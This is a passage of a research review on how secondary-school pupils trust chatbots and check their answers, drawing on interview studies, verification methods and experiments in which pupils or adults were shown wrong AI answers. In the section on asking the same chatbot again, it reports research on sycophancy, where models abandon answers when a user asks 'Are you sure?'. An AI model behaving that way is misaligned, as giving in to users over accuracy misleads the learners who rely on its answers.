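Qiu and colleagues then interviewed 15 of the pupils, aged 16 to 19, and concluded that trust was consistently high regardless of a pupil's psychological traits. The questionnaire scores give little support for calling trust high, because the averages for boys and girls combine to about 36 points, the midpoint of a scale from 12 to 60.

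Both results may be right. One of the 12 statements was about depending on a chatbot completely, while the interviewees talked mainly about schoolwork. A pupil can trust a chatbot's chemistry answers and still reject the idea of depending on it for everything. The researchers also chose interviewees who had a lot of experience with chatbots, and people who distrust a tool seldom use it much.

The most trusting remark came from one of the least experienced interviewees, a 16-year-old girl who had used DeepSeek for less than a month. She said that if she was unsure about a question and chose B, and the chatbot said D, she would "definitely believe it". This may be sensible, because a pupil guessing among four options will be right a quarter of the time and a chatbot will usually do much better. Her remark doesn't show whether she would also defer when she had good grounds for B, which would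 be over-reliance.

Bad experiences did little to reduce the group's trust. Fourteen of the 15 pupils had received unsatisfactory answers, some containing made-up information. One got fictional references while writing an essay, and another got distorted or invented answers about less common topics in Chinese literature, history and philosophy. Most kept using the chatbot, and many blamed the way they had asked. They reworded the question or tried again in a new chat.

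Pupils who blamed their own question were sometimes right, since a vague question can produce a poor answer. But a pupil who treats an invented reference as her own mistake learns nothing about the chatbot, so the next reference will look just as reliable to her. Some pupils responded more usefully by asking fewer questions of the kind that had gone wrong. Zhou's pupils drew a stronger lesson. All 16 who had trusted the wording said they became warier after seeing errors.

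### How far the interviews can be trusted

The counts from these interviews can't be generalised to all pupils. Zhou recruited only regular users, aimed for variety, and chose later interviewees to develop ideas from earlier interviews. Nineteen out of 21 therefore does not mean that 90% of Chinese pupils use chatbots to save time. The Greek and Shanghai interviewees were also all users, so none of the three studies would include a pupil who tried a chatbot once, found a mistake and gave up. Sceptics are probably more common among pupils in general than two in 21.

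Interviews are better at showing how a judgement develops. When a pupil recalls that an answer looked professional, that she believed it and that a bad mark later changed her mind, the order of events suggests why she trusted the answer and why she stopped. But she is describing her first impression in hindsight, and may remember herself as more naive than she was. Zhou also warns that pupils may have played down copying and exaggerated how much they checked.

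An interviewer can misunderstand a pupil who calls a chatbot "trustworthy". In workshops run by Ozturk and colleagues, a pupil who had made two chatbots, one designed to give wrong answers, called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do. If other pupils use the word this way, some who call ChatGPT trustworthy may mean only that it reliably gets their homework done.

Zhou had no record of the answers that the pupils described. The 16 who trusted fluent wording may have been right to accept nearly everything they read, or they may have copied errors without noticing. Zhou suggests checking this by comparing pupils' accounts with their chat histories, drafts and screen recordings.

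## How pupils check an answer, and what their checks miss

A pupil Zhou interviewed asked a chatbot about photosynthesis and got an answer that swapped the two stages and mixed up their inputs and outputs. In the light-dependent reactions, a plant uses light to split water, releasing oxygen, and to store energy in two molecules, ATP and NADPH. In the light-independent reactions, it uses that energy to turn carbon dioxide into sugar. The pupil saw the mistake immediately because they had memorised the whole process from the textbook. Zhou doesn't name the chatbot, but the interviews took place in spring 2025, and current models are probably less likely to make this mistake.

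### Comparing the answer with what one knows

All 21 of Zhou's pupils checked answers against what they remembered from the textbook or class, or against basic scientific reasoning. One doubted any answer that contradicted a chemistry teacher with 20 years' experience. This check takes seconds, so a pupil can apply it to every answer.

Pupils who check an answer against what they already know can catch only errors that clash with that knowledge. Zhou's pupils with a stronger background in science described noticing subtle problems, while those with a weaker one often said they could detect only obvious errors. Suppose a chatbot confuses the light-dependent and light-independent reactions of photosynthesis. A pupil new to the topic might notice a mistake if the answer said that the light-independent reactions capture sunlight, because that contradicts their name, but she would have no reason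 to object if it said only that they release oxygen.

In an example from Education Week (2024), a chatbot wrote that an unknown British soldier fired the first shot at the Battle of Lexington, which began the American Revolution, and that two or three British soldiers died there. In fact, nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldiers died. Both errors sound plausible to anyone who has not studied the battle.

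A pupil can check a calculation without knowing the result in advance. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), a study of university students, distinguishes between solving the problem independently and reading the chatbot's steps for errors. Solving the problem again takes about as long as doing the homework without help, so a pupil in a hurry will probably just read the steps. But a faulty step is easy to miss, and most of the girls in Solyst and colleagues' study who did not redo the long multiplication accepted the wrong result.

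Sometimes people know enough to doubt an answer but not enough to reject it, so they need another source. One learner in *Think Before You Accept* (2026), a study of how people handle AI's writing suggestions, was "not really sure" whether a claim was true and wanted to read more before accepting it.

### Textbooks, websites and teachers

Seventeen of the 21 pupils in Zhou's study checked answers against other sources, mostly when they could not judge an answer themselves or when the stakes were high. They usually started with textbooks and other official materials, then tried reputable websites, and asked a teacher or a high-achieving classmate when it was especially important to be right.

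One pupil's rule was to trust the chatbot if it matched the textbook and otherwise to go with the textbook. This would work well for photosynthesis, because most textbooks show the two stages in a diagram, with arrows for what goes in and what comes out. A pupil new to the topic could find the mistake in a few minutes, but she would have to compare the statements one by one. The swapped answer uses the right words, such as water, oxygen and carbon dioxide, so a pupil who only skims the chapter will find the same words there and may think the textbook confirms the answer.

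Textbooks are less help with questions outside the syllabus. Websites cover far more, but pupils can find the choice overwhelming, as some did in *Investigating Conversational Agents to Support Secondary School Students Learning CSP* (2026), a study of computer science lessons. They may also choose badly. A 2021 study of 3,446 American high school pupils, cited in the Education Week article, found that they placed great trust in a website's superficial features. A pupil who checks a fluent answer against a smart-looking website may be judging both by appearance.

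Asking a teacher is the slowest of these checks, and too slow for homework due the next morning. One of Zhou's pupils wrote down the chatbot's explanation of any point likely to come up in the college entrance exam and asked a teacher about it the next day. Unlike a textbook, a teacher can also notice when a pupil has misunderstood a correct answer.

How much effort checking takes also depends on the question. *Conversations over Clicks* (2025) found that checking took little effort for narrow questions but much more when the learner was exploring a subject, and that verifying every step was unsustainable. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), people who used a checking tactic in their web searches and chats were not significantly more likely to reach the correct answer. They may have checked mainly on the hardest questions, which would hide some of the benefit.

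### Reading laterally when there is no author

A pupil who checks an answer against a website first has to judge the website. The education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched historians, university students and professional fact-checkers judge websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the page and study it, while the fact-checkers soon left it and opened new tabs to see what others said about the organisation behind it. Wineburg and McGrew called the fact-checkers' method lateral reading. *Althea* (2026) summarises the result as fact-checkers substantially outperforming novices.

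A chatbot's answer often names no author or organisation to look up. Researching the company that made the chatbot doesn't help much, since the same chatbot produces both right and wrong answers. The pupil has to look up the claim itself, for example by searching for which stage of photosynthesis releases oxygen. This is more work than ordinary lateral reading. A fact-checker who finds that an organisation is unreliable can be wary of everything on its site, but a pupil who has confirmed one sentence of a chatbot's answer still knows little about the next.

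Wineburg told Education Week (2023) that pupils do not read laterally of their own accord but can learn to. Teachers can already use lessons that apply the method to AI, including Mah's lesson in *How do I fact-check AI search results?* and the Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims*. There is much less research on whether pupils check chatbot answers this way when no teacher has asked them to.

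Looking up a claim on Google now often produces another AI answer. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026 and found that Google put an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the results for 14% of them. The rate was 65% for searches phrased as questions and 84% for those beginning with "how". Most of the searches were about sport and entertainment, so the rates for school questions may differ. A pupil who types in a question may think she has found an independent source when she has only read another AI's answer. An assessment reported in CSBA's *New risk assessment of AI features included in Google Search* rated these summaries "Unacceptable", partly because their wrong answers are worded as confidently as their right ones.

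### Asking the same chatbot again

One of Zhou's pupils asked a chatbot the same physics problem three times in a row and got three different answers. At most one could be right, so a check that took a minute or two showed that the chatbot was unreliable on that problem, which the pupil could not have seen from a single answer.

Getting the same answer each time is only weak evidence that it is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed the work of 53 people on a graduate computer science course, who put graduate-level science questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times each. In 77% of cases, the full-size GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of these consistent answers were wrong. In the other cases, its most common answer was wrong about 65% of the time (calculated from Ding's figures).

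School questions are far easier than these, and GPT-4.1 is an old model, so a pupil's chatbot would be wrong much less often. Asking again is still a weak check, because a model can repeat a learned error as consistently as a fact. But if the photosynthesis answer was a one-off error, asking again would probably produce the correct answer, which appears in many textbooks. The pupil would then see that the two answers conflict and have a good reason to open her own textbook.

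A pupil might ask "Are you sure?", which can make a chatbot change its answer whether or not the answer was right. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers when asked this question. *Not One Belief* (2026) says earlier research also found that the question lowers accuracy. Researchers call the tendency to go along with the user sycophancy.

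Newer results are less discouraging. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that a challenge can lead a model to correct itself if it can write out its reasoning before it answers. But *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tested eleven leading models, points out that a count of changed answers includes both corrections and cases where the model gave in. Similarly, if a chatbot apologises and swaps the two stages back, a pupil can't tell from the apology which version is right. Asking again in a new chat is a better test, because the chatbot has no earlier answer to defend or abandon.

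### Asking a second chatbot

A second chatbot is most useful as a check if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91%.

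Checking an answer with a second chatbot can still catch many errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a standard formula in which two models that are each wrong with probability p, and whose errors have correlation r, are both wrong with probability p² + r × p(1 − p). When models judged whether claims were true, the average correlation between their errors was about 0.25. Pairing models from different families made little difference to how many false claims both accepted.

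Suppose two chatbots each get 5% of school questions wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, the first gets 50 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the second would also get two or three of those 50 wrong. With a correlation of 0.25, it would get about 14 of them wrong, and a pupil who trusted the chatbots whenever they agreed could miss all 14. The chatbots would disagree on the other 36, which the second would get right, and on about 36 more that only the second would get wrong. The pupil could therefore find most of the first chatbot's errors by looking up about 70 answers in the textbook instead of 1,000. This estimate may be too optimistic for the best chatbots, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

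Pupils can also ask a chatbot to judge a claim and explain its verdict. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 80 adult crowdworkers, using GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. Each person judged 20 claims based on Wikipedia, half of them false, from a collection written to fool people. People with no help were right 59% of the time. Those who read ten Wikipedia passages were right 73% of the time and took 2.5 minutes per claim, while those who read ChatGPT's explanation did about as well (74%) in one minute.

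These averages hide a large difference between the claims that ChatGPT judged correctly and those it got wrong.

| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

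When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than chance. Those who believed it often did so because it looked convincing or because they knew nothing about the topic. The most common reason for rejecting it was that it contradicted itself. Many of those who rejected a correct explanation relied on a guess or on personal knowledge, which could be wrong, as when one person misremembered a tour of Alcatraz.

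*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar problem using 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong, and people who saw its answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not. The questions were chosen for their difficulty, so the result is weak evidence of how often pupils would be misled on ordinary homework.

Relying on chatbots to check information might also weaken people's own judgement. A study described by MIT News followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news items were fake. *Althea* reports that they were 21% more accurate with a chatbot's help, but that their accuracy without it had fallen by the end. The evidence is thin, since 38 of the 105 people recruited did not finish and none of the tasks was schoolwork.

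### Opening the cited source

When a chatbot or search summary links to its sources, a pupil can compare the answer with the page it cites. In William & Mary's class activity *Lateral Reading with AI* (2026), pupils google a question, copy a short piece of the AI summary, and open two of its cited sources to find the passages it probably used. They then look for a page that the summary does not cite. This check would expose the photosynthesis mistake if the pupil found the right passage and compared it carefully with the answer.

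Pupils can quickly spot some invented references by opening the link, because it leads nowhere or to something else. Such references were still a problem in 2025, when *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval* found that none of the eight chatbots was fully accurate. Grok and DeepSeek did better than ChatGPT.

Even when a source is real, it may not support the claim. Xu and colleagues split the AI Overviews they collected into 98,020 claims and used software to compare each with the cited pages. They found no support for 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the sources disagreed about 1.4%. The total of 11% may be too high, because the software did not read the videos and social media posts that some Overviews cited. If these supported every doubtful claim in those Overviews, the total would fall to about 5%. The total also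 does not measure how many claims are false, because a true claim may be missing from the cited page and the page itself may be wrong.

The typical AI Overview contained 12 claims and cited eight pages. Checking every claim against every page would take a pupil much longer than reading about the topic in a textbook, so she would do better to check only the claims she intends to use.

People rarely open the sources cited in AI summaries. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with a summary, according to PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*. The study did not cover pupils, and many of the searches were probably too trivial to need checking.

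### Why pupils skip checks they know they should make

Several of Zhou's pupils said they were more likely to skip external checks when a deadline was close. One, with an assignment due the next day, would change the chatbot's text a little and hand it in. This pupil expected to correct any mistakes once the teacher pointed them out, but also said teachers don't check every point in detail. Any mistake the teacher misses will therefore stay uncorrected, and the pupil may revise from it later.

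Another pupil put a question mark next to unchecked answers as a reminder to look them up later, but usually forgot about them once the rush was over.

Adults skip checks for similar reasons. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI's output at least sometimes. Common reasons for not checking were that the task was unimportant, that checking defeated the purpose of using AI to save time, and that they trusted the answers. Some had checked at first but stopped as their trust grew.

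About 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. This saves time, but Kelley and colleagues warn that it may miss errors that are hard to spot. A pupil new to photosynthesis would not find the swapped answer suspicious, so she would not open the textbook that would have corrected it.

People can check an answer and still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed the defects. Some ran only general checks that did not reveal the problem, and others misread evidence of it. A pupil makes a similar mistake if they count rereading a chatbot's answer and finding it clear as a check.

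### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Checking may become less effective as chatbots improve, because people are worse at finding rare things. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage for weapons. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Wolfe's later experiments suggested that people had mainly become more willing to decide that nothing was there, while their ability to tell images with a target from those without had changed little.

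Reading homework answers is very different from searching images, so these percentages may not carry over to pupils. If the same pattern holds, pupils will miss a larger share of chatbot errors as those errors become rarer, but fewer in total. In Wolfe's experiment, people would have missed about 35 targets in 1,000 images when half the images contained one, and only 3 when one in 100 did.

Checking is also less worthwhile when errors are rarer. If one answer in 50 is wrong and each takes three minutes to check, a pupil who checks them all will spend two and a half hours for every error she could find. Few pupils would do that for ordinary homework, and it would seldom be a good use of their time. It makes more sense to check the answers they plan to learn for an exam, and the minor dates and quotations that chatbots are more likely to get wrong.

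## Experiments in which pupils were shown wrong answers

In October 2024, 36 final-year pupils at ten Estonian schools worked through eight maths puzzles in an online questionnaire. Below each puzzle was a screenshot of an answer, with working, from ChatGPT, which was then running OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, could therefore count how many wrong answers each pupil accepted and how many right ones each rejected.

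The pupils were 18 or 19 years old. The puzzles came from the Kangaroo competition's set for the seventh and eighth grades, so the maths was not advanced. Puppart and Aru chose wrong answers that looked trustworthy at first but contained mistakes a critical reader should find. Pupils had no time limit and were told to get as many puzzles right as possible. For each puzzle, they first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and if they decided not to, they picked their own from four options.

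Pupils accepted 75 of the 144 wrong answers they saw (52.1%) and rejected 41 of the 144 right ones (28.5%). Only two of the 36 pupils accepted no wrong answers. *Gümnaasiumiõpilaste liigne tuginemine ChatGPT valedele soovitustele* (Puppart, 2025), a thesis on the same data, reports that 11 pupils accepted one, ten accepted two, eight three and five all four. This is close to the spread that chance would produce if all the pupils were equally likely to accept a wrong answer, so the result doesn't come from a few careless pupils.

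| Puzzle with a wrong answer | A mistake in ChatGPT's answer | Accepted it | Rejected it, then chose another wrong answer | Rejected it, then solved the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugs among five friends | Says one friend hugged nobody, though another hugged all four of the others | 17 | 10 | 9 |
| Four people's ages | Uses an age of 6, which is not one of the four ages given | 21 | 5 | 10 |
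| Two clocks | Makes a clock slow when its owner thinks it is fast | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| A faulty scale | Gives one object a weight of −200 grams | 19 | 15 | 2 |
| All four | | 75 | 47 | 22 |

Puppart argues that final-year pupils could notice these mistakes without being able to solve the puzzles. This is plainly true of the negative weight, yet 19 of the 36 pupils accepted the answer based on it. They may have read only the conclusion, or skimmed the working and taken its length as a sign that the answer was right.

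### Rejecting an answer and correcting it

The clock puzzle was the hardest to correct. Tiit thinks his clock is 5 minutes fast, but it is really 10 minutes slow. Leo thinks his clock is 10 minutes slow, but it is really 5 minutes fast. Both look at their clocks at the same moment, and Tiit concludes that it is 12:00. What time does Leo think it is?

Tiit subtracts 5 minutes from the time on his clock, so it must show 12:05. The clock is actually 10 minutes slow, so the true time is 12:15. Leo's clock is 5 minutes fast, so it shows 12:20. Leo adds the 10 minutes he thinks it has lost and concludes that it is 12:30.

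ChatGPT wrongly put Tiit's clock at 11:55 in its first step. If Tiit sees 11:55 and thinks it is 12:00, he must believe his clock is slow, but in the puzzle he believes it is fast. A pupil could find this contradiction by rereading one sentence of the puzzle. Even if every later step were correct, this mistake would lead to an answer of 12:20.

Half of the pupils accepted ChatGPT's wrong answer. Of the 18 who rejected it, 17 chose another wrong time and one chose the correct time, 12:30. If all 18 had guessed among the four options, four or five would have been right, so many of them had probably made a mistake of their own.

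Across the four puzzles, pupils who rejected a wrong answer found the right one 32% of the time, not much more often than by guessing. They did far better on the puzzles about hugs and ages (19 of 34) than on those about clocks and the scale (3 of 35). Researchers who measured only over-reliance would count all 69 rejections as successes. Noticing a chatbot's error helps a pupil with homework mainly if she then opens a textbook or asks someone, because otherwise she may replace the chatbot's mistake with her own.

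### A text about ChatGPT's errors

Before the puzzles, Puppart and Aru randomly divided the pupils into two groups. Both groups read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its uses. One group, of 19 pupils, also read that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, how to write a good prompt, and what kinds of mistakes it makes, with screenshots of real errors. In one screenshot, ChatGPT named the statesman Jaan Tõnisson as Estonia's first Olympic silver medallist, but the medallist was Martin Klein. These 19 pupils read for an average of 4.3 minutes, and the other 17 for 0.9 minutes.

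Pupils who read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group. The difference is not statistically significant, as chance alone would produce one at least this large about 24% of the time (p = .236). The paper's p-value appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. That would fit the hypothesis in Puppart's thesis that the text would reduce over-reliance. A two-sided test would give about .47.

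The text had a clearer effect on how pupils judged right answers. Pupils who read it rejected 36.8% of right answers, compared with 19.1% in the other group (p = .025). If the 19 pupils who read the text had behaved like the others, they would have accepted five or six more wrong answers and rejected 13 or 14 fewer right ones.

These figures can show how well pupils told right answers from wrong ones (discrimination), separately from how readily they accepted answers overall. The simplest measure of discrimination is the percentage of right answers pupils accepted minus the percentage of wrong answers they accepted. The difference was 25.0 percentage points without the longer text and 14.5 with it.

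Psychologists often prefer a measure called d′ ("d prime"), from signal detection theory, which deals with how people tell a signal from noise. It converts the two shares into positions on a bell curve and subtracts one from the other:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. d′ is 0 for people who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, however many they accept, and about 2 for people who accept 84% of the right answers and 16% of the wrong ones. For the pupils without the longer text, d′ is 0.874 − 0.148, or about 0.73. For those with it, d′ is 0.336 − (−0.033), or about 0.37.

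Averaging the two positions, instead of subtracting one from the other, measures how ready a group is to accept answers. A group that leans neither way scores 0.

| | Without the longer text (17 pupils) | With the longer text (19 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Gap | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |
| Discrimination (d′) | about 0.73 | about 0.37 |
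| Readiness to accept | about 0.51 | about 0.15 |

Puppart and Aru do not report the last three rows, which are calculated from their group averages. The text made pupils more reluctant to accept ChatGPT's answers, including the right ones. There is no sign that it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. With so few pupils, the fall in d′ could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that the text made them worse at this.

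Comparing studies only by how often people accepted wrong answers can be just as misleading. In an experiment with 359 people, reported in Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, participants followed a chatbot's wrong advice 79.8% of the time, far more often than the Estonian pupils did. But they also followed its right advice 92.7% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.62, between those of the two Estonian groups.

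### Why the text may have failed

The text warned pupils that ChatGPT can fail at simple logic problems and that its errors are hard to predict. This gave them good reason to doubt its answers but little help in deciding which ones to doubt. Pupils then saw eight logic problems. Rejecting more answers was a sensible response to the warning, but pupils who could not find the mistakes would have had to choose which answers to reject more or less at random.

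Most of the text's advice was also of little use for checking a screenshot. Pupils were advised to ask ChatGPT the same question several times, ask for its reasoning and verify facts in other sources. But they could not ask again, the screenshots already showed the reasoning, and a search engine would not help much with an invented puzzle about Tiit's clock.

Puppart's thesis suggests that the pupils adopted a rule of thumb like "if you don't know, don't trust". The later paper questions this, because general distrust should have made them accept fewer wrong answers too. The objection has some force, since if the text had changed only the pupils' readiness to accept answers and left d′ at 0.73, they would have accepted about 35% of the wrong answers, not 49%. But with 19 pupils, each of these percentages is uncertain by more than ten points in either direction, so the rule of thumb remains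 a plausible explanation.

Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance among university students. They also cite one by Chiang and Yin, who warned people that an AI system did worse on unfamiliar data. That warning reduced over-reliance, perhaps because people then knew where errors were likely.

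Taking more time is another possible remedy. Puppart and Aru link over-reliance to fast thinking, and pupils who spent longer deciding on ChatGPT's wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41). But pupils who spent longer on right answers rejected more of them (0.35), which one would not expect if time simply improved judgement. Some slow pupils may have tried to solve the puzzle themselves, got a different answer and trusted their own. Puppart also suggests that the right answers were to easier puzzles, so abler pupils quickly saw that they were correct.

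The longer text did not slow pupils down. They took an average of 1.56 minutes to decide, compared with 1.64 in the other group.

### How far the Estonian result can be trusted

The paper's title says that the text "does not reduce" over-reliance, but a study of 36 pupils is too small to establish this. The 95% confidence interval for the change in over-reliance, calculated from the published averages, runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13, so a large benefit is still possible. The increase in rejected right answers is also uncertain, and could be anywhere from about 2 to 33 points.

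Puppart and Aru may also have affected the comparison by excluding five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text. This is reasonable if the aim is to test what happens when pupils read it, but hurried pupils in the other group stayed in, since their text took less than a minute anyway. The group with the longer text may therefore have ended up with more conscientious pupils, which should have made the text look more effective than it was.

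A pupil may have rejected ChatGPT's answer because she wanted to solve the puzzle herself, even if she didn't think the answer was wrong. Puppart and Aru tried to discourage this by removing ChatGPT's answer from the four options once a pupil rejected it, so a pupil who rejected a right answer could no longer give it. In one puzzle, a lion is hidden in the third of three rooms. A pupil who rejected that answer and then worked it out herself would not have found "third room" among the remaining options. She might then have guessed that ChatGPT had been right, and trusted it more on the next puzzle.

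This rule also lowered the pupils' scores. On average they got about 3.5 of the eight puzzles right, while a pupil who accepted every answer would have got four. If the missing options had been restored, some pupils who rejected right answers would have solved the puzzles themselves.

No group did the puzzles without ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show how many pupils the chatbot misled. Few of those who rejected its answer about the clocks could solve the puzzle, and many of those who accepted it would probably have failed without it too. Some may have accepted it as a guess, since everyone who took part could enter the prize draw for bookshop vouchers, whatever they answered. In a small pilot, though, seven people with a secondary education accepted a quarter of the wrong answers, and each time they said they were fairly or completely confident.

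Puzzles also differ from most homework in that a pupil can check the answer using only the information in the puzzle. She may not be able to check the date of a treaty from the question alone, so the pupils should have found these errors easier to catch than false facts. On the other hand, puzzles take effort, and a pupil who wants to check a date can look it up in seconds.

Puppart and Aru chose the answers in their experiment so that half were wrong. Chatbots make far fewer mistakes in ordinary schoolwork. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in which human tutors in UK classrooms reviewed 3,617 messages drafted by the AI tutor LearnLM and found factual or language errors in five. In one, LearnLM misquoted a pupil's answer about the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and another contained a stray word in Chinese. A tutor's messages are largely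 hints and questions, which contain fewer claims that could be false than full answers do, but the error rate was still far below 50%.

Whether a warning does more good than harm depends greatly on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and pupils accept and reject them at the rates in the experiment. Those who had read the longer text would accept one or two fewer wrong answers than the others and reject about 174 more right ones. These numbers are only an illustration, because real pupils would probably become more trusting if nearly every answer were right. Rejecting a right answer also does less harm in homework than in the experiment, because the pupil can look it up in a few minutes, but doing this for 174 answers would take a whole day or more of schoolwork.

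### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A larger experiment with adults tested whether features of an answer can help people judge it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight yes-or-no questions each, with answers attributed to an invented AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers had prepared the answers in the summer of 2024 using ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity.

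| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The negative gaps mean that people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This happened because the researchers used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the wrong answers were usually more plausible. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the gaps themselves.

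Adding an explanation made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Adding sources increased agreement with right answers by about 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. So the sources helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which the Estonian text did not. Unlike a general warning, which applies equally to every answer, a source can support one answer and contradict another.

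Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a source. On questions that Theta got wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time when they opened a source and 24.2% of the time when they didn't. Even when they opened a source, they got most of these questions wrong, although Kim and colleagues had found the sources to be genuine, relevant and generally accurate. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit of opening a source.

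Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One, from Theta, included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3% of the other wrong answers with explanations. Some of this difference may come from the questions themselves, since only three had contradictory explanations. Even so, people accepted most of the self-contradictory answers when they could have refuted them using only the text in front of them, much as half of the Estonian pupils accepted a negative weight.

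*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not make them significantly more accurate. The students' confidence was not a reliable sign of whether they were right.

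### Prior knowledge in physics

*How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein, 2023) tested whether people who know more about a subject are better at spotting a chatbot's errors. In February 2023, 102 university physics students in Göttingen rated four answers to each of three mechanics questions. All the answers were labelled as ChatGPT's, but the researchers had written one of the four, which was correct. The other three came from the version of ChatGPT available that January and were wrong, incomplete or misleading. Current models are far better at physics, so the study is now useful mainly as evidence of how readers judge answers.

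Most of the students had seen the first question and its solution a few weeks earlier. On a five-point scale, they rated the correct answer 4.0 on average for scientific accuracy and the three faulty ones about 2.1. They rated the faulty answers about 3.6 for language, so they could recognise that an answer was well written without believing it.

The third question, which was new to them, was why scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of water collect in the middle when someone stirs the water. Friction slows the water near the bottom, which sets up a weak current that flows inwards along the bottom, up through the centre and down the sides, carrying the scraps with it. One of ChatGPT's answers instead mentioned a "buoyancy effect" and a "natural balancing of the currents". The students rated its language as highly as that of the correct answer. According to the abstract, they also rated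 the two answers equally for scientific accuracy, but the results section shows a small, statistically significant advantage for the correct answer.

Before reading the answers, the students estimated how many points out of six they would score on each question in an exam. On the two easier questions, those who expected to do well saw a bigger difference in accuracy between the correct answer and the faulty ones. On the hardest question, the students' estimates were almost unrelated to the difference they saw. Dahlkemper and colleagues cautiously treat the estimates as a sign of prior knowledge, although students can misjudge what they know. Confidence may have been a poor measure of ability on a question that nobody had studied.

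School pupils probably find this harder than the physics students did, because they usually see one answer, while the students saw four and could notice where the answers differed. Research on younger children also suggests this. According to *AI just keeps guessing* (2025), earlier studies found that how well children aged 8 to 13 judge AI's answers depends heavily on their age and prior knowledge.

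People who know the subject and look for errors may still miss them. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 university engineering students analysed a solution by OpenAI's o1 model that contained three errors. Eleven students found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none, so together they found 56% of the errors. One student solved the problem independently, got the same wrong answer as ChatGPT and did not know what to do next. Solving a problem again is one of the most thorough internal checks, but it fails when the student and the chatbot make the same mistake.

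Students who know some physics can also be cautious about right answers. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026), 20 students on a physics course asked a chatbot to solve a problem. Most used ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 mini, and three used Gemini 3 Flash. All 20 solutions were correct, but no student accepted one outright after the first reading. Sixteen leaned towards accepting it but wanted to check one or two points, and four did not accept it. The sixteen showed good practice rather than under-reliance, since such checks take little effort and they did not reject the solution. Because the study included no wrong solutions, it cannot show whether the same caution would have caught an error.

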